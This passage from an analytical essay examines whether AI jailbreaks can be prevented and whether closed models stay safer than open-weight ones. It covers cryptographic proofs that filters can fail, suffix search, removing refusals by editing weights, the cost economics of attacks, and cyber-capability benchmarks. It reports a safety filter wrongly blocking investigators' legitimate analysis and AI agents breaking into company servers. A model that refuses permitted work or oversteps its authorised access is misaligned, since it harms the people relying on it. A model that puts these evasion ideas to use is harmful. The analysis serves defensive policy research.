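The attacker puts a harmful request into a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A sentence can usually continue in many natural ways, and the attacker encodes the puzzle by choosing among them. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time or tell that the prompt contains one. The proof depends on the existence of secure time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers widely assume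 but have not proved.

Blocking strange-looking prompts would not help against this attack, because a filter too fast to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones. However, Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove only that models exist for which no such filter works. They had to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. Nobody has to build a model like that, and the proof doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT behaves this way.

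Two other theorems cover more powerful filters but apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. An outsider can't add a key to a closed model's weights, though a customer who can fine-tune the model might in principle teach it a private code.

The researchers also prove that filters on a model's answers can fail, even when the filters have more computing power than the model. For this proof, they assume that it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful, as with a long business plan whose effects nobody can foresee. They note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A classifier meant to catch instructions for making nerve gas is much closer to that situation.

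Ball, Gluch and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to the history of cryptography. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had considered mostly theoretical. A simpler version of such an example is a request written in an encoding that the monitor can't read.

The proofs apply only to filters without access to the model's internals, so the impossibility claimed in the title doesn't extend to every filter a developer could build. For example, they don't rule out the first stage of Anthropic's newer system, which reads Claude's internal activations. That doesn't make it secure, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers have had weaknesses.

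### How jailbreaks differ from software faults

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a security flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and check that the attack no longer works. The correction removes the flaw itself, so variations of the attack fail too.

When a language model complies with a disguised request, the behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, not from a line of code that developers could correct directly. The same weights also help the model write poems and answer chemistry questions. Developers therefore train the model or a classifier on examples and hope that it will handle similar cases properly. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, argues that nobody can give strong guarantees about these models because nobody knows exactly how they work.

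The fix for Fable 5, for example, stopped nearly all uses of the reported technique but made false alarms more common. A good software patch would normally stop the reported attack every time without affecting other functions. Anthropic also says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

The contrast is less sharp for whole systems. Programmers can fix individual flaws, but large programs still contain others, and companies keep releasing security updates for years. Some flaws come from a program's basic design, and changing a few lines can't fix them. People trust software with their money anyway, because banks also limit transfers, watch for fraud and reverse some of the damage.

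External classifiers narrow the gap further because a developer can replace one without risking the model's other abilities, much as a programmer can replace one part of a program.

### Security as a matter of cost

The most important reply to all these arguments is that an imperfect defence can still be valuable. A lock is useful if opening it takes a burglar more effort than the contents are worth. The proofs show that a successful attack exists under certain conditions, but not how much effort an attacker would need to find it.

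A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ suffixes of ten tokens. If only a few of them jailbreak a model, nobody could find them by trying suffixes at random. GCG makes the search practical, but only for someone who has the model's weights.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. On average an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts, so

expected cost = *c*/*p*

If one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs 10 cents, a successful jailbreak costs $100 on average. If the developer makes attempts ten times less likely to succeed, the average rises to $1,000.

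On a hosted service, each failure may also get the attacker banned. If the chance of this is *b* and a new account costs *a*, the expected cost for a small *p* becomes roughly

(*c* + *ab*)/*p*

If each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban and a new account costs $20, the attacker can expect to lose about 50 accounts, which raises the total cost from $100 to about $1,100. Someone who attacks a downloaded model faces no bans, so the cost stays at $100.

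This calculation treats attempts as independent, but attackers learn from their failures, which raises *p* as they go. It also covers only the effort needed for the first success. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it or publish it for others to use with almost no effort. Patches are therefore useful even if new jailbreaks keep appearing. An attacker who needs weeks of help has to keep finding new jailbreaks if the provider blocks each one within a day, but may need only one if the provider takes months.

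Whether a given cost provides security also depends on the attacker. A few thousand dollars would deter a bored teenager and most petty criminals, but not a government. Nasr and colleagues warn against confusing such protection with cryptography, where breaking a good code would take more computation than anyone can perform. In their view, a defence that someone can break by renting a cluster of processors for a day isn't secure in that sense. A defence that relies on cost can also weaken as computing gets cheaper and attack programs improve.

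FAR.AI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how far developers can prevent jailbreaks. After testing four closed models, FAR.AI said in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "all of this is fixable", because every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

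Both claims can be right, because FAR.AI's covers only the known techniques it tried, which two of the four models withstood, while Anthropic's covers every technique that anyone might invent. A company could block every attack in FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to a method that nobody has published.

Neither FAR.AI nor Anthropic holds the extreme version of its view. FAR.AI writes that someone with enough resources can break any leading model. Anthropic, which has an interest in persuading people that some jailbreaks are unavoidable, says that its classifiers make successful ones very resource-intensive to produce. Both measure progress by how much effort an attacker needs. By that standard, xAI can't excuse the easy jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 by saying that perfect security is unattainable, since two competitors' models resisted the same attacks.

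## Whether the shared weakness cancels the advantage of closure

Attackers get past the safety filters of closed models as well as open ones, and hardly anyone expects a complete repair of either. This suggests a simple argument against closure:

1. Attackers can jailbreak both closed and open models.
2. Developers cannot fully repair either kind.
3. Therefore, closed models are no more secure than open ones.

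The first premise is true and the second is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 100 people want forbidden help. With a closed model, five of them get it after several days' work, and the provider then blocks their technique. With an open model, 95 get it in an afternoon and can keep getting it for years. Both premises hold in this example, yet the closed model is more secure.

### The missing premise

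The argument holds only if open and closed models are also alike in the resources a jailbreak takes, the chance that somebody notices it, and what anyone can do to stop it afterwards.

For some pairs of models, the shared weakness does cancel the advantage of closure, measured by the effort an attack takes. In Cisco's tests, several open models resisted attack prompts in conversation better than the closed Gemini 3 Pro did. In many other pairs, the closed model is still harder to attack, especially when the attacker can change the open model's weights.

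Closed models keep an advantage in detection, because a developer can't see what an attacker does with a private copy of an open model. Anthropic, by contrast, discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

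Closed models also keep their advantage in stopping a jailbreak after it is discovered, because the provider can repair or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, accept that closed models did better in several safety studies. But they list ways to get past closed models' safeguards, such as fine-tuning services, coded requests and less common languages, and add that complete prevention may be impossible. They conclude that it is "not clear" that closed models are definitively safer, but not that the shared weakness cancels the advantage of closure. They also concede that developers can't repair open models after release.

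They expected the gap to narrow as attacks on closed models grew stronger and safeguards for open ones improved. That has not happened in every case. The best-defended closed services have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, while editing the weights still removes most open models' refusals.

Eiras and colleagues' stronger point about recall is that closed weights don't always stay closed. Some companies install closed models on their customers' own computers, where the developer may be unable to withdraw them. An early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of its models. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they were public a week later. A company whose weights leak loses most of the advantages of closure. The risk of leaks is a reason to guard the weights carefully, but it doesn't show that guarding them is pointless.

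### What an open model adds to the risk

Even if open models are easier to jailbreak, the additional jailbreaks may do little extra harm. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to existing dangers. In early 2024, they tried the steps on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
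|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or governments automate the search for flaws | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
| List existing defences | Companies use layers of protection and reward people who report flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
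| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of success with an open model | Many real cases, and non-experts can now do it easily |
| Ask how easy new defences would be | AI also helps defenders find flaws | Hard, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will stay in use |

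They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. The second case concerns image generators, but it shows that removing a model's safeguards can lead to real harm when the model is good enough and runs on cheap hardware.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the studies had not shown how much open models added to the dangers they described, not that the dangers were imaginary. Their low estimate for hacking is now out of date, because by July 2026 an open model could complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network.

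Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they argue that developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable future models, at least at first. They point out that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also states that safeguards on open models are easier to remove.

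The two groups disagree less about safety filters than their conclusions suggest. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an open model's developer can't monitor its users, who can remove its refusals. They only warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, since its filters may be poor. The groups differ mainly in what they compare. Seger and colleagues, who have future models in mind, mostly compare publishing a model with offering it through a controlled service. Kapoor and colleagues mostly compare the models of early 2024 with the tools people already had. An open model can have much weaker safeguards than a closed one and still add little risk if neither can do anything very dangerous.

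### An attacker with a choice of models

A better argument against closure is that attackers blocked by one model's filter can switch to whichever other model is easiest to use, as long as it can do the job. They don't need the best model, so a strong filter on one model may prevent very little harm.

Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses could turn to another closed model instead of an open one, such as Grok 4.5, which was far easier to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. But xAI could fix or withdraw Grok, whereas a capable open model remains available whatever its developer does.

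Let *c* be the average cost of completing a task with a closed model that has no filter, *j* the cost of getting past its filter, and *o* the cost of completing the task with an open model, including the removal of its refusals. An attacker who knows these costs will pay

min(*c* + *j*, *o*)

Without the filter, the attacker would need effort *c* with the closed model or *o* with the open one, and would choose whichever was less. If the closed model takes less effort, its filter can add at most *o* − *c*, however good it is. If the open model takes less, the filter adds nothing. The filter matters most when no open model can do the task, because the attacker then has to get past the filter, find some other kind of help or give up.

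Suppose an attacker wants to break into a small company's network. UK AISI and CAISI report that, on a simulated network of this kind, the best closed model with its external safeguards off completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, and the open Kimi K3 did so in one of ten. If an attempt costs $70 with the closed model and $50 with the open one, a successful attack costs $100 on average with the closed model and $500 with the open one. The table adds the cost of a jailbreak, which the attacker can reuse on every network. The table's two jailbreak prices are close to FAR.AI's estimates for the weakest and strongest closed models it tested, though its estimate for the strongest was a lower limit.

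| Route | One network | 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, $60 jailbreak | $160 | $5,060 |
| Closed model, $14,000 jailbreak | $14,100 | $19,000 |
| Open model | $500 | $25,000 |

If the filter is weak, the attacker uses the closed model. If it is strong, an attacker with one target uses the open model instead, so the filter has raised the cost of the attack from $100 to $500. A stronger filter wouldn't raise the cost further.

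An attacker with 50 target networks would pay for the expensive jailbreak if it kept working. The two routes cost the same at 35 networks, so if the provider blocks the jailbreak before the attacker reaches that number, the open model would have been cheaper. The provider can therefore raise the attacker's costs by blocking jailbreaks, but only up to what the attack would cost with the open model.

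The example leaves out the risk that failed attempts would alert the company under attack, which would be a serious drawback of using a model that fails nine times in ten. It also assumes that a jailbreak would keep working throughout a long attack.

### How far open models lag behind

A closed model's filter therefore protects mainly the abilities that open models lack. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that closed models keep this lead in hacking for four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

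AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a technically minded beginner to others that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. The four-month figure is the gap between those release dates.

The seven-month figure comes from the simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Kimi K3, which appeared the month after GLM-5.2, reached step 17, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer networks.

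Barry later reached a similar estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finding that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened.

The filters on closed models may add no protection for older abilities. AISI looked at tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro both completed every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. An attacker who knew this would choose DeepSeek even if Opus 4.5 had no filter. DeepSeek occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

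The gap can also be small when the closed model is recent. In autumn 2026, the AI evaluation company Vals had several models attack two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on the tests, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's. In the harder scenario, where the models had to pass through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

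Open and closed models seem to differ most on long, difficult attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of hacking than to reliability over a long operation, such as recovering from setbacks. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* described a new test on a simulated network with much stronger defences. With their safeguards off, two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading closed models in July, failed every time. If open models are still six months or more behind closed ones, they would probably fail too.

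The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168, so most of what an outsider would spend on an attack like this would go toward getting past OpenAI's filters. AISI cautions that its network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

Because closed models keep improving, a six-month lag means that their filters always guard roughly the latest six months of progress. AISI calls the lag a preparation window, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

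The window may be too short for some of this work. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws that became public in October 2026 and cites a report that cyberattack responders were struggling to keep up.

The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate covers only hacking. For AI abilities in general, the institute cites outside data that put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but the gap in a particular field such as biology could be quite different.

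The substitution argument also assumes that attackers know what each model can do and are willing to switch. Many apparently don't switch. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups that jailbreak commercial chatbots to plan attacks. The people Anthropic caught misusing Claude for biology had also chosen a closed model. They may have wanted its greater ability or used a model they already knew. A filter can stop or expose careless attackers even when better-informed ones would have used another model.

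### Whether outside scrutiny makes open models safer

Supporters of open models also argue that openness improves security. Their best-known recent statement is an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 companies as signatories that day, including Nvidia and Palantir, while PPC Land gives the original number as 77 organisations. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

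The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they consider closed models "not inherently safe", because these can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. A few closed models would also be single points of failure. With open weights, a large community can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers do with open-source software.

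Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to use the results to judge whether open models are riskier. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell computer chips, hosting or products for open models.

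Seger and colleagues use a list of five factors, from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, to judge whether publishing something helps defenders more than attackers:

- whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway
- whether each side can use it
- how many people will work on solutions
- whether good solutions exist
- how easily those solutions reach the people who need them

Open-source software does well on this list. Attackers can often find its flaws without seeing the code, a fix usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. An open language model does worse because attackers can learn a great deal from the weights that they couldn't learn otherwise, and retraining tends to reduce a weakness without removing it.

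The last factor damages the letter's argument most, at least for misuse, because people who want forbidden help have no reason to install a safety update. Suppose outsiders find 100 jailbreaks in an open model and 30 in a closed one. If the closed model's provider blocks 25, those 25 stop working for everyone. The open model's developer could fix all 100 in a new version, but anyone with the old version could still use them.

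Scrutiny helps people who want a model's weaknesses fixed, such as a company that runs a chatbot on an open model, but the developer or host still has to make the fix. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week jailbreaking an earlier Kimi model until it gave instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, but had received no reply by the time of the report.

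Research on open models can also benefit other models. Researchers have used open weights to study how refusals work and why they fail, which they could hardly have done through a chat service. AISI staff also do research that requires access to weights. Developers of closed models can use the findings and deliver improvements to all their users, so this research may protect closed models against misuse more than it protects open ones.

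The letter's complaint about closed models is still partly valid. Outsiders can find jailbreaks by sending prompts, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but they can't examine the weights for hidden faults or check a provider's claims about its filters. Seger and colleagues suggest giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access without publishing the weights. This would allow some of the scrutiny that open weights allow, though the company would normally choose who gets access.

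### Defenders who need the models too

Safety filters can also hinder people who are trying to stop an attack. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and an incident at one signatory, Hugging Face, supports this. The company runs a popular website for sharing open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, its investigators wanted to take the attackers' software apart to see how it worked. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used open models instead.

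This false alarm had real consequences, and an open model was a practical remedy because nobody had to ask permission during the emergency. But published weights may not be the only remedy, because a provider could approve investigators in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI already give some trusted organisations versions of their models with fewer restrictions.

There is some evidence that such programmes work. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large US companies to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies without access, but only about 40% more than 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the model.

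Selective access is more likely to include a large bank than a small hospital or charity. All of them can use open models, and cheap ones make it affordable for a company to test its own network. But defenders who rely on open models have tools that are several months behind the best, so an attacker who jailbreaks a leading closed model would be better equipped than they are.

Whether wide access favours defenders probably depends on how quickly they can act on what they learn. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it. Amodei worries more about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In that case, the attacker would have the advantage even if both sides had the same model.
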